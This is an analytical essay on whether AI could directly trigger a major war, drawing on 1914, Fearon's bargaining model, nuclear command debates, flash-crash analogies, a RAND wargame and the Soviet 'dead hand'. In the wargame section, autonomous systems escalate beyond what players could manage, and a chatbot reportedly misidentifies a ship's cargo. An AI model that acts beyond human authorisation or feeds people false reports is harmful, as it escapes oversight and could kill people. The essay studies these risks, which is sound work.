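# Could AI Directly Trigger a Major War?

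## How wars start and what a direct cause would be

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to analyze intelligence, pick targets, plan operations and defend themselves. A major war here means sustained fighting between states that includes at least one great power on each side or draws great powers in, so a border clash that ends within a week does not qualify. Most people who write about AI and war accept that AI affects the risk of a major war, but they disagree about whether a machine's own act could start one or whether AI can only change what people know, fear and are able to do when they choose to fight.

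Whether AI could directly trigger a major war depends partly on what counts as the cause of a war, which historians and political scientists were debating long before militaries used software in command posts.

### The trigger and the conditions

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot and killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Luck played a large part. Another conspirator's bomb had bounced off the archduke's car that morning, and officials then changed the route. Apparently nobody told the driver of the first car, who turned onto the original route. The motorcade had to reverse, and the archduke's car stopped in front of Princip.

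Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia a month later, and most of the explanation for the First World War lies in the weeks between. According to *July Crisis 1914*, an entry in the scholarly encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, an Austrian envoy went to Berlin on 5 July and obtained the "blank cheque", a promise of German support even if a war over Serbia became a European one. Two days later ministers in Vienna agreed, with only the Hungarian prime minister dissenting, to send Serbia demands so severe that it would almost certainly refuse. They timed the note for 23 July, when the French president would be at sea on his way home from Russia, and gave Serbia 48 hours to reply. German leaders thought they could win a war then, but doubted they could once Russia had enlarged its army and improved its railways. Most of the men who made these decisions were willing to risk a European war, though they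 did not want one.

The assassination was the trigger, the event that set off the war when it came. The conditions were the alliances, fears, military plans and decisions that allowed a murder in Bosnia to have that effect. Neither was enough alone. The great powers had lived with much the same tensions for years and had settled earlier crises by conference and mediation. The generals in Vienna who wanted war with Serbia had lacked an occasion for it, and Franz Ferdinand had been among those holding them back. An account that stopped at the driver's wrong turn would leave out nearly everything important, but that doesn't mean a different trigger would have had the same effect or that another was bound to come along.

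### Direct, indirect and mixed cases

On a *direct pathway* to war, an AI system's own action or malfunction starts the fighting or the escalation. *Computer says, "war"?* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) gives two examples: encounters between autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles that escalate out of control, and automated responses to a cyberattack. In both, hostilities start without anyone deciding at that moment to go to war.

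On an *indirect pathway*, people choose to fight after AI has changed their power, their beliefs or the time they have to decide. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe all three effects in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They expect a race between the United States and China to speed up the automation of warfare, make the balance of power harder to judge and raise fears that a rival is about to pull ahead. The political scientist Nori Katagiri makes a similar distinction. He thinks AI is unlikely to become a major cause of war across the cyber and conventional domains in the near future, but likely to affect the chance of war by redistributing military capability and by introducing errors that push states into conflicts they did not want. The same distinction appears in the title of a 2026 AI Frontiers essay, *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans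 Might*.

In the mixed case, a machine supplies false information and a person acts on it. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* summarises CNN reporting of a similar case in spring 2026, in which US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo.

The mixed case counts here as indirect because a person still had to give the order, and could have asked for the underlying evidence or waited. Direct and mixed cases also need different remedies. Better checking, and more time for it, can prevent a mixed case, but neither helps if the system acts before anyone sees its output. Preventing a direct case therefore means limiting what machines may do without an order.

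AI is still a direct cause of a war if a human approved the action but was not really in a position to refuse. For example, an officer's approval is a formality if they have ten seconds to decide, no access to the evidence and standing instructions to confirm whatever appears on the screen.

This definition of a direct cause is narrow. Someone could show that AI is very unlikely to start a war directly without addressing most of the danger, because a war that began with a chatbot's error and a hasty order would count as indirect.

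The direct pathway includes escalation, meaning a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, as well as its first shots. Escalation comes in three types:

- It is *deliberate* when a government raises the stakes knowing that it is doing so.
- It is *inadvertent* when a deliberate act crosses a line its author did not see. A commander might bomb a radar to protect aircraft, for example, without realising that the enemy also relies on it for warning of a nuclear attack.
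- It is *accidental* when nobody in authority intended the act at all, as with a malfunction or an unauthorised launch.

A weapon that fires itself by mistake causes accidental escalation. Bad advice from software is more likely to cause inadvertent escalation, because a person deliberately follows the recommendation but misjudges how the other side will react. There is little evidence on how often either would happen. *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists several such routes to escalation, including brittle recommendations to defence planners and weapons that act too fast for crisis signalling, but notes that researchers had explored these claims only through literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative wargames.

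### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

If conditions matter so much, we need to know which ones lead to war. Hostility is not enough, since many hostile states stay at peace for decades. Most political scientists start from James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon asks why states fight when war destroys things both sides value, and both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war would eventually produce.

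In a simple example, two states, A and B, dispute a piece of territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 whoever wins. On average, war is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A prefers any peaceful share above 0.5, and B prefers any above 0.3, which leaves A less than 0.7. Both states are therefore better off with any peaceful split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 than with war.

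That set of settlements is the *bargaining range*. In general it runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, where *p* is A's chance of victory and the two *c* terms are the costs of war to each side. Its width is the sum of the costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, the range moves to between 0.7 and 0.9, but its width doesn't change. A lopsided balance of power therefore changes how much each side gets, but doesn't by itself give either side a reason to fight.

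The costs in this model are relative to the stakes, so two states with little to gain from beating each other have high costs in Fearon's sense, even if the fighting would do little damage.

The result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, even if nobody knows it exactly, and that neither side prefers an even chance of everything or nothing to a certain half. It also assumes that the prize is divisible, which looks like the weakest assumption, since two claimants cannot both sit on one throne. Fearon thinks real disputes are rarely indivisible, because states can add money, link one issue to another or take turns. Robert Powell (2006) argued that a bargaining range exists even when the prize cannot be split. Two states could in principle agree to draw lots for it, and the difficulty would be getting the loser to accept the draw.

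To explain a war, including one that involves AI, one therefore has to show what kept the two sides from finding a settlement in the range, or from trusting it once they had found it. Pointing to an arms race or the lack of a world government is not enough.

### How bargaining fails

The first obstacle is *private information*. Each government knows more about its own strength and willingness to fight than the other does, and each has reasons to mislead. It may exaggerate its resolve to win concessions, or hide a capability so that the enemy can't counter it. If both sides overrate their chances of winning, they may not see the range at all.

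Fearon uses July 1914 to show why governments cannot reliably find out whether a rival will fight by asking. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military action against Serbia. He was telling the truth, but a Russia that meant to back down would have said the same thing, and Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". German leaders were also concealing things. The chancellor avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, partly because the question would have made Germany look like the aggressor.

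Governments can easily make threats they don't mean, so to be believed they resort to riskier signals, such as mobilising troops. These are more believable because they are dangerous, and a state may knowingly risk war to show that it is serious.

Secrets about military capability can also prevent a peaceful settlement. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan knew far more than Russia did about how well the reformed Japanese army could fight and how it planned to. If Russia had known this too, it might have made the concessions Japan wanted. But Japan could not convince Russia simply by announcing its strength, and explaining its plan might have ruined it. Military AI seems likely to make this problem worse because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, it is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles.

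*Commitment problems*, in which both sides can see the deal but neither can trust the other to keep it, are the second obstacle. They lead to two kinds of war, whose names are easy to confuse.

A *pre-emptive war* begins because the attacker believes the other side is about to strike. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers and no sheriff. Each prefers peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In the earlier example, if war costs each side 0.1 and A wins with probability 0.75 when it attacks first but 0.5 when B does, A will hold back only if peace gives it at least 0.65, and B only if peace gives A no more than 0.6. No split meets both conditions. Peace becomes unenforceable once the gap in the chance of winning between striking first and striking second (0.25 here) exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war (0.2).

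Fearon doubts that this extreme case has caused many wars. Even in 1914, when leaders saw great value in moving first, they did not conclude that one side would attack regardless of what diplomacy achieved. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept, so that other mistakes are more likely to lead to war.

A *preventive war* begins because the attacker expects to be weaker later. Fearon considers this motive the more common of the two, and he quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started this way. Even if the declining state does not expect an invasion, it fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. The rival may sincerely promise restraint now, but it cannot bind itself to keep that promise. If the expected shift in power is large enough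 compared with the losses from fighting, attacking now can be rational. Powell found that large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power underlie several types of commitment problem. That finding applies readily to AI, since some governments hope AI will give them a sudden lead and others fear that a rival will gain one.

The remaining obstacle is *leaders who do not bear the costs* of war. Fearon calls it very important in practice but sets it aside. His model treats each state as a single actor, whereas in a real war soldiers and civilians do most of the suffering. If A's ruler personally loses nothing by fighting, the lower end of the range rises from 0.5 to 0.6, which halves the room for a deal. If the ruler also gains 0.1 or more from the war itself, for example because it silences opponents at home, the range closes.

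Fearon also leaves out irrational leaders, and he leaves out honest analysts who reach different conclusions from the same facts because the facts are too complicated. Both matter for AI, which could help people understand complex situations or could make them wrongly confident that they do.

### Where AI sits in armed forces in 2026

Armed forces use AI for many jobs, few of which involve a machine deciding to attack. In intelligence analysis, software sorts intercepted signals, satellite images and documents. Targeting systems suggest what to strike, and planning tools draft and compare courses of action. In cyber operations, AI helps find weaknesses and defend against intruders. Drones use it to navigate and recognise objects. Automated self-defence systems respond to an attack faster than a person could, such as warship guns that can fire on incoming missiles without waiting for an order.

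The United States has been pushing AI into most of these areas at once. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to speed up the use of AI in intelligence, planning and administration. The department later said that more than 1.3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform, within five months, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*. During the war with Iran, Hegseth said the military was using "every tool of AI", according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. Further expansion is likely. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND Corporation study (Burdette et al., 2026), advises the US military to look for uses of AI that exploit mass, deception, cyber resilience and mission command (leaving subordinates free to decide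 how to carry out an order).

Much of the technology comes from companies that also sell to the public. Erskine and Miller trace this to late 2024, when Anthropic and its partners offered the Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies, Meta opened its Llama models to similar users, and OpenAI partnered with the weapons maker Anduril on air defence.

For the question of direct causes, the important distinction is between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. Once someone activates an *autonomous weapon*, it selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. A *decision-support system* gathers, sorts or interprets information, or recommends actions, for a person who decides. Both can use the same software. For example, a program that classifies an approaching boat as hostile is part of an autonomous weapon if its output fires the gun, and part of a decision-support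 system if its output appears on an officer's screen.

Most public debate has concerned AI's use on the battlefield, including the software that recommended targets for Israel in Gaza. Erskine and Miller want more attention given to the earlier decision to go to war. They consider it inevitable that existing AI will soon contribute more directly to that decision. Their evidence includes reported trials in which contractors used machine learning to anticipate enemy attacks. Forecasting an attack is quite different from advising a president on whether to fight, but a forecast of an imminent attack could lead to a pre-emptive war.

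In principle, a decision-support system can start a war only indirectly, because a person always decides whether to use force. How much protection that person offers depends partly on *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when the evidence should raise doubt. Trusting a reliable instrument becomes automation bias only when people fail to notice or act on signs that it has gone wrong. Erskine and Miller suspect that fluent chatbots strengthen this tendency, since people may mistake a well-written answer for the product of reasoning and judgement.

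Authority can also pass from people to machines gradually. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025), a Swedish organisation that studies catastrophic risks, warns that many separate steps of automation add up to a shift that perhaps nobody chose or fully understood.

*Human control* is the usual safeguard, but governments use the phrase loosely. In the strict sense, it means that a person decides whether to use force and has the information, time and authority to refuse. A "human in the loop" may see only the machine's summary, have only seconds to respond, or both. One source familiar with US military policy told CNN that AI in targeting was "ramping up" with "no real guidance" on how that human would prevent the deaths of civilians or friendly troops.

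## The case that AI will not start a major war by itself

Most doubts about AI as a cause of major war start from the fact that a faulty machine can fire a missile but can't mobilise an army, keep it supplied for months or turn down a ceasefire. Sustained fighting between great powers takes thousands of orders after the first shots, and until quite late either government can decide to stop. A machine could still trigger a war, as Princip did by assassinating Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, but governments would have to respond to its mistake by choosing to fight, and the sceptics think they almost never would.

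### Six ways AI could lead to war

Four researchers at RAND, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, made this case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2025. Their article, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, examines these pathways:

- **Shifts in the balance of power.** AI could give a state such a large military or economic advantage that its leaders see new opportunities for aggression.
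- **Preventive war.** Leaders who expect a rival to gain an advantage of that kind might attack to stop it.
- **Cheaper aggression.** If AI cuts the human and material costs of fighting, leaders may have less reason to hold back.
- **Upheaval at home.** AI could disrupt an economy and a society badly enough that leaders turn on a foreign enemy to deflect public anger.
- **Accidents.** An AI system could take military action that nobody intended, because it malfunctioned or its operators lost control of it, and so start a crisis or make one worse.
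- **Bad advice.** Decision-support systems could give leaders false information or very hawkish recommendations, which makes miscalculation more likely.

Only the accidents fit the narrow definition of a direct cause. Bad advice is the mixed case, and the other four are reasons for leaders to choose war. The RAND researchers still conclude that none of the six is likely to trigger a major war directly. They seem to be using "directly" more loosely, to say that AI alone would not be enough to cause a war.

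Those who think AI will not start a major war by itself point to restraints that are older than AI. Leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, and nuclear deterrence discourages aggression. Institutions, human oversight and crisis-management procedures limit the risk further.

These restraints work better against some pathways than others. Deterrence affects leaders who are weighing what they could lose, so it should do most to prevent wars that are opportunistic, diversionary or expected to bring few losses. It is less reliable against preventive war, because a leader who expects to lose the ability to deter may think waiting is more dangerous than attacking. Deterrence cannot prevent a malfunction, so the case against accidental war has to rest on what governments do afterwards.

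Fearon's bargaining model shows why nuclear deterrence matters so much to the argument. In the earlier example, war did 0.1 of damage to each side, and A had a 0.6 chance of winning territory worth 1. Now suppose both sides have nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike, and that war would on average do 2 of damage to each. War is then worth 0.6 − 2 = −1.4 to A, so A would rather give up the whole territory than fight. If AI raised A's chance of victory to 0.95, war would still be worth −1.05, so even a big shift in military power wouldn't make war attractive while the expected damage stays that high.

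Fearon concludes that even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed equal. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), considers AI that can match or outdo people at most valuable tasks. To escape retaliation, a state with such AI would have to destroy or intercept almost all of its rival's nuclear weapons at the first attempt, without ever having rehearsed the attack under real conditions. The rival, meanwhile, could deploy decoys, move its forces unpredictably, disconnect its networks from the outside world or add new means of delivery. In the same collection, Mueller, a RAND researcher, cautions that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so fear of a disarming strike could lead to a preventive attack even if such a strike is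 not feasible.

### From a malfunction to a war

Deterrence and political choice explain why leaders rarely want a great-power war. The argument that one is unlikely to start by accident depends instead on how many things would have to go wrong in succession.

To start a war by itself, an AI system has to make a mistake near a rival's forces, and most military AI is nowhere near them. In the AI Frontiers essay, Peter W. Singer, who writes about technology and war, points out that the great majority of military applications are in support roles such as medicine and logistics. An error in a spare-parts forecast, for example, may ground some aircraft, but it won't kill anyone in a rival's forces.

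The mistake then has to do serious harm. Many faults would end with a drone in the sea or a missile that hits nothing. Even if people die, war would still require the rival to conclude that the attack was deliberate, and it will usually have some evidence that it wasn't. A government that wanted a war would probably open with many coordinated strikes, so a single strike with no other forces on the move looks more like an accident.

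Even then, a war starts only if both governments fail to contain the incident. The side at fault can apologise, pay compensation and ground the system. The injured side can retaliate once and stop, or it can accept the explanation, as the United States did after an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987.

Some invented numbers show how quickly these conditions reduce the risk. Suppose that AI systems cause 20 incidents a year near a rival's forces, that a tenth of them do serious harm, that the rival reads 5% of the serious ones as deliberate, and that the two governments fail to contain 5% of those. The expected number of major wars a year is then:

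20 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.005

On average, there would be two serious incidents a year, one apparently deliberate attack every ten years and one war every 200 years. That rate of war is low, but not negligible for an event that could kill millions of people. If it stayed constant for 50 years, the chance of at least one such war would be about 22%.

The result is not a forecast. Doubling all four inputs would change it to one war in about 12 years, and halving them all would change it to one in 3,200 years. The calculation also keeps the number of incidents constant even as armed forces put AI into more of their equipment. If incidents rose tenfold and nothing else changed, the result would be one war in 20 years.

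The most important assumption is that the links are independent, so that a government is as likely to misread an accident, and as likely to contain it, in a quiet year as in a standoff over Taiwan. That can't be right, because in a standoff the two sides' forces operate closer together, suspicion is higher, there is less time to investigate, and backing down does a leader more political damage. These all raise the risk at the same time, so multiplying the averages for ordinary times underestimates it.

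Software can also make the links depend on one another. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that errors could spread through connected systems and that automation bias is worst under the stress and time pressure of a crisis. The warning is about nuclear decisions, but it applies more widely. If a faulty sensor feed leads a ship to fire on the wrong target, the same feed may inform the admiral who has to work out what happened. The admiral would then be more likely to defend the shot than to apologise for it.

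AI could also lower the risk of war. A deadly accident might frighten both governments into talking, and better sensors might help them recognise it as an accident. Some Chinese scholars expect AI to have a calming effect of this kind, according to a survey for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI by Saalman (2026), *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*. A 2018 Tsinghua University report argued that better reconnaissance would give leaders more credible information when they could not guess each other's intentions. In 2022 an academic at Dalian Maritime University similarly argued that more reliable early warning would leave less room for misjudgement.

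### Why leaders would keep nuclear launch to themselves

A machine that could launch nuclear weapons would bypass most of this chain. The harm would be immense, the other side might have only minutes to work out whether anyone had intended the launch, and containment would probably fail. Sceptics therefore need a separate reason to think that no government will give a machine that power.

Singer's main reason is political. Whether to use nuclear weapons would be the most important decision of a leader's life, and people who reach the top of politics usually trust their own judgement. Singer doubts that an elected leader would let an AI pick a Supreme Court nominee, let alone decide on a nuclear strike. Even proposing to hand over the nuclear decision could end a leader's career. Singer notes that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time",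 and the leader would be asking voters to pay for changes to a vast command system built over three generations.

Autocrats have even less reason to share the decision. According to Singer, only the chairman of China's Central Military Commission, who is also the Communist Party's general secretary, can authorize a nuclear launch. Saalman cites research that places nuclear authority with the commission and expects its launch orders to go straight to the missile units, bypassing the joint command that would run a conventional campaign. A ruler who keeps generals away from the decision is unlikely to hand it to software, which engineers or intruders could alter.

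The argument is less convincing for retaliation. A ruler who expects to die in the first minutes of an attack may want a way to strike back without giving the order, and automation could provide one. Naming a human deputy would also work, but an autocrat might see a deputy with launch authority as a threat.

Singer also gives technical reasons for keeping machines out of the decision. One is that there are no data on how to fight a nuclear war, because nuclear-armed states have never fought one with each other. A more capable model might still reason well about a situation without precedent, but its makers would have no real cases to test it against. Simulation is a poor substitute for real cases. Shanahan thinks no current model can capture the whole US nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis, and he considers wargames and exercises necessary but not sufficient.

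A launch system would also need adversarial robustness, meaning that an opponent could not change its behaviour by manipulating its inputs. AI developers have found this very hard to achieve. Nuclear rivals would have strong reasons to look for ways to make the system miss a real attack or detect one that isn't there.

Singer's last reason is that planners have little need for AI in nuclear targeting. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck more than 10,000 targets, and both sides used AI to track moving targets. Iranian crews brought out hidden missiles, US drones hunted for them, and analysts then had to work out whether each strike had succeeded. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, are for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance.

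That comparison fits an attack on a city or a fixed base better than an attack on another country's nuclear forces. Missile submarines and mobile launchers are hard to find, and Shanahan worries that AI able to find them reliably would weaken confidence in a secure second strike. Singer's essay is also somewhat inconsistent about time. He says that armed forces adopt AI partly to save time, but feel no such pressure in nuclear warfighting. Later he warns that manoeuvring hypersonic missiles could cut a leader's time to respond from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. A leader with so little time might not hand the decision to AI, but would have strong reason to want faster analysis of the warning.

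Singer mentions the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi and a US law on human involvement in nuclear decisions, but he puts less weight on them because governments can change or ignore such rules. China's official language has since shifted. Saalman notes that a November 2025 white paper returned to a broader call for human control of "relevant weapon systems", without singling out nuclear ones.

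### What armed forces are buying

If Singer is right, there should be little sign of governments trying to automate nuclear decisions. His most specific evidence is a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). He says none of them was for a project using AI for nuclear decisions.

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) describe the requests in *China's Military AI Wish List*, a report for a Georgetown University research centre. They gathered documents the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, translated them with a language model, and then read a large subset by hand, looking mainly for projects on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting. They don't report searching for nuclear projects, so the count of zero comes from Singer.

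The lack of any request to automate nuclear command in these documents is only weak evidence that the PLA has no such plan. All the documents were public, many were for small experimental projects, and the PLA was trying to attract companies that had not worked with it before. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. A plan to automate nuclear command would almost certainly be secret and would probably go to an established state contractor, so it would be missing from this collection even if it existed. The absence is still slight evidence, because the PLA was surprisingly open about other sensitive subjects, including offensive cyber operations and satellite tracking, and a broad effort to automate nuclear decisions might have left some trace.

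The same documents show that the PLA wants AI to inform senior decision-makers. Probasco and colleagues found requests for systems to predict social unrest and political tensions from news, social media and business data, and for others to help allocate resources and set military objectives. They think the PLA may want such systems partly because it distrusts its own officers' judgement. Senior leaders could make every important decision themselves and still depend on AI for the information behind it.

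Nuclear forces may be heading the same way. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures, but he considered its use in neighbouring systems "all but certain". The US Air Force alone has more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications systems, and many ordinary sensors and networks feed into them. Saalman's survey, which draws on technical, media and industry reports as well as official ones, lists Chinese radars and early-warning platforms among equipment with AI-enabled functions. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, points out that a state can use AI for anything from early-warning data to targeting while people remain part of the decision.

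Singer argues that leaders would not blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. Katagiri likewise doesn't expect governments to heed AI recommendations on the use of force. Both may be right about a president who receives an AI recommendation to start a war. But a president would find it harder to resist a false report on a question they have no prior judgement about, such as what a ship is carrying or whether a radar track is real.

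### Conventional clashes

The political argument is much weaker outside the nuclear field. A president may insist on making the decision to launch nuclear weapons, but no president approves every move of a patrol drone or every shot from a warship's automated guns. The technical argument also changes, because Singer says armed forces need AI to find small, moving targets quickly. He may be right that Chinese leaders want machines that follow orders from Beijing, but a machine ordered to return fire must still determine whether someone has fired.

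Xi has agreed to keep AI out of nuclear weapons control, while PLA writings on operations and tactics push for autonomous systems and AI-enabled "kill chains", the steps between finding a target and striking it. Wortzel, an analyst quoted on this split by The Washington Times (2025), fears that in a crisis a rival could misread which decisions people make and which machines make.

Such a misreading would affect whether the rival takes an accident for a deliberate attack, which is one of the most important links in the chain. A US commander who believes that Chinese officers approve every shot will assume that someone meant to fire. But if everyone knows that machines fire on their own, a government could attack on purpose and blame the software, and an honest apology would be harder to believe.

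A conventional clash may also be hard to keep from escalating to nuclear weapons. Experts interviewed for *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) say that decisions about nuclear targeting and escalation are becoming harder to separate from conventional ones. Saalman notes that US policy calls for "human control" over nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" over the use of conventional force. It is unclear which standard should apply to an aircraft or missile that can carry either kind of warhead. Even if only a person can authorize a nuclear launch, that person could have to decide whether to launch in a crisis that a conventionally armed machine started.

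Countries hide what their military AI can do, so Singer expects rival systems to meet for the first time in a live, high-stakes situation, where he thinks miscalculation is "almost certain". Past incidents between human crews may therefore be a poor guide to how often encounters between AI systems would escalate.

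## The case that a machine could set off a war

People who think a machine could set off a major war mostly accept that governments would have to fight the war. They disagree with sceptics about the situation leaders would face when they could first intervene. If software had already sunk a ship or broken into a nuclear warning network, leaders would have to choose between retaliation and restraint with sailors dead or their defences in doubt, and they would find it much harder to hold back than an hour earlier.

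### When automated defences fire on each other

Suppose two navies, A and B, face each other in a disputed strait, and both have set their air defences and drones to respond to threats without waiting for an order. A clash could go like this:

1. One of B's surveillance drones loses its radio link and drifts towards A's destroyer.
2. The destroyer's defence system wrongly classifies the drone as an attacker and shoots it down.
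3. B's network registers a lost drone, an active fire-control radar and heavy jamming. Its designers set it to treat that combination as the start of an attack, so B's other drones fire at the radar.
4. A's system detects real missiles on their way and fires at the craft that launched them.
5. Officers on both sides look at their screens and find that the enemy is shooting at them.

Only one classification in this sequence was wrong. Every later shot was a response to real fire, and each navy could honestly tell its government that it had acted in self-defence. Testing might not have prevented the clash, because B keeps its software's rules secret and A can't test its own software against them.

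The officers in charge might have full authority to stop the exchange but not know enough to do so. Breaking Defense (2024) describes a tabletop exercise about a South China Sea crisis in which both the United States and China had large forces of unmanned submarines, ships and aircraft. It points out that remote control sharply limits what operators can perceive, even when the link is working.

Ryan Fedasiuk, an analyst of Chinese technology, warned in Foreign Policy's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* that weapons on high alert could mistake a routine incident for an attack and respond automatically. He noted that American and Chinese nuclear command systems still required a human decision, but that shipboard defences could already act without one.

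Those defences are still far from the fourth step in the example, though. A gun that protects a ship from missiles fires at the missiles and stops when none are left. For the exchange to grow, someone must have allowed a machine to fire at the ships, aircraft or bases that the missiles came from. Navies have a reason to allow this, since a ship that only shoots down drones may run out of ammunition before the enemy runs out of drones. Whether they allow it probably affects the risk more than how capable the software is.

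### The "flash war" analogy

Analysts such as Paul Scharre call an exchange of this kind a "flash war", after the "flash crash" on US financial markets on 6 May 2010. That afternoon an investment company's program began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace of selling by the volume of trading, regardless of price. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. At its lowest point the Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day, and most of that fall happened within minutes. The index recovered most of the loss before the market closed.

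The programs did roughly what their owners had told them to do. Each firm kept its rules secret, each set of rules made some sense by itself, and the combined effect was too fast for people to follow. The same could be true of two automated defence networks.

The crash ended partly because the Chicago futures exchange had a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading automatically when prices move too far too quickly. Trading stopped for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after it resumed. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. In a battle, nobody has the authority to pause both sides, and a sinking cannot be undone. Trading firms could also safely switch off their programs, as many did that day, but a captain who switches off a ship's defences to calm things down may lose the ship to the next missile.

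In other ways an accidental war would be slower than a market crash and harder to keep going. A sell order arrives within milliseconds, but a missile takes minutes, a ship takes hours or days, and an army that isn't already at the border takes weeks. Launchers also run out of ammunition, and people have to reload them. The analogy therefore fits best in cyber operations, missile defence and attacks on satellites, where an exchange could be over in seconds or minutes. At sea, a flash battle seems much more plausible than a flash war. An hour of automated fire could kill hundreds of people, but both governments would then have some time to decide how to respond.

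### An early wargame

RAND researchers looked for this kind of escalation in a wargame, which Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Wong explained the design in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The game was set in a future where China dominated its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. Every side had AI and autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

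In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Wong said the machines escalated in ways that people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". Before the game, the team had wondered whether robots might destroy other robots without anyone caring much. Instead, the fighting continued until people died, and Wong recalled that the game changed after that.

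The players also used their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. Handing control to a machine can make a threat more believable because it is dangerous, as mobilising troops does in Fearon's account. But it may be a worse signal than mobilisation, because satellites can photograph moving troops but can't detect a change in a drone's software. A government could therefore take on the danger without its rival noticing the signal.

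The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. A commander might hold fire for ten minutes as an invitation to talk, but software built to find threats might register only that the enemy had time to move. AI has improved a lot since 2020, and a current language model could probably recognise the pause as a possible signal, but this would help only if the model had some influence over the weapons and enough time to use it.

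RAND called the study exploratory and asked for more wargames. A single game can show that this kind of escalation is possible, but not how often it would happen. There was also no matching game with crewed forces, and people have escalated many wargames without autonomous machines, so the result can't show how much of the escalation was due to the machines. The scenario started with a tense region full of autonomous weapons, so the game didn't test how likely that situation was.

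### The Soviet "dead hand"

With nuclear weapons, a single automated decision might be enough to start a major war. Singer argues that leaders will insist on making the launch decision themselves, but this is less convincing if the leaders are already dead. The Soviet Union built a system for that situation.

Its official name was Perimeter, but it is better known as the "dead hand", and it entered service in 1985. Soviet planners feared *decapitation*, an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts them off before they can order retaliation. Accounts by people who worked on the system differ in places, but most describe a sequence like this:

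1. The high command activated the system during a crisis.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes of light, radiation and shocks in the ground.
3. Other equipment checked whether the links to the military leadership still worked.
4. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
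5. If those officers gave the order, rockets carrying radio transmitters flew across the country and sent launch commands to the surviving missiles.

Machines thus collected the evidence, transferred the authority and delivered the order, while people switched the system on and made the last decision. Soviet officials apparently considered a version without the officers and rejected it. On these accounts, the dead hand is a precedent for automating nearly everything around the launch decision, though Rendall and colleagues call it a precedent for automating such decisions themselves. The officers' control was also fairly weak, because they had the authority to refuse but hardly any information beyond what the system gave them.

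A small nuclear power has more reason than a large one to automate retaliation. Suppose an attacker would gain 1 unit by disarming it but lose 20 if it retaliated with any surviving missiles. If killing the leader would reduce the chance of retaliation to 3%, the attacker's expected loss is 0.6, which is less than the gain, so the attack looks worthwhile. An automated system that raised the chance of retaliation to 50% would raise the expected loss to 10. The United States and Russia already have missile submarines that could retaliate after a first strike, so automation would add much less to their deterrent. Rendall and colleagues expect automated launch to appeal most to weaker states whose position is worsening.

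A law North Korea adopted in September 2022 calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. The law doesn't specify whether people or machines would carry out the strike.

A government in that position could knowingly accept some risk of a mistaken launch. Suppose the system cut the yearly chance of a disarming attack from 1% to 0.2%, but added a 0.3% chance of launching in error. The government would halve its own risk of nuclear war, from 1% to 0.5%. If its rivals had never meant to attack, they would face a new risk that they could do little about.

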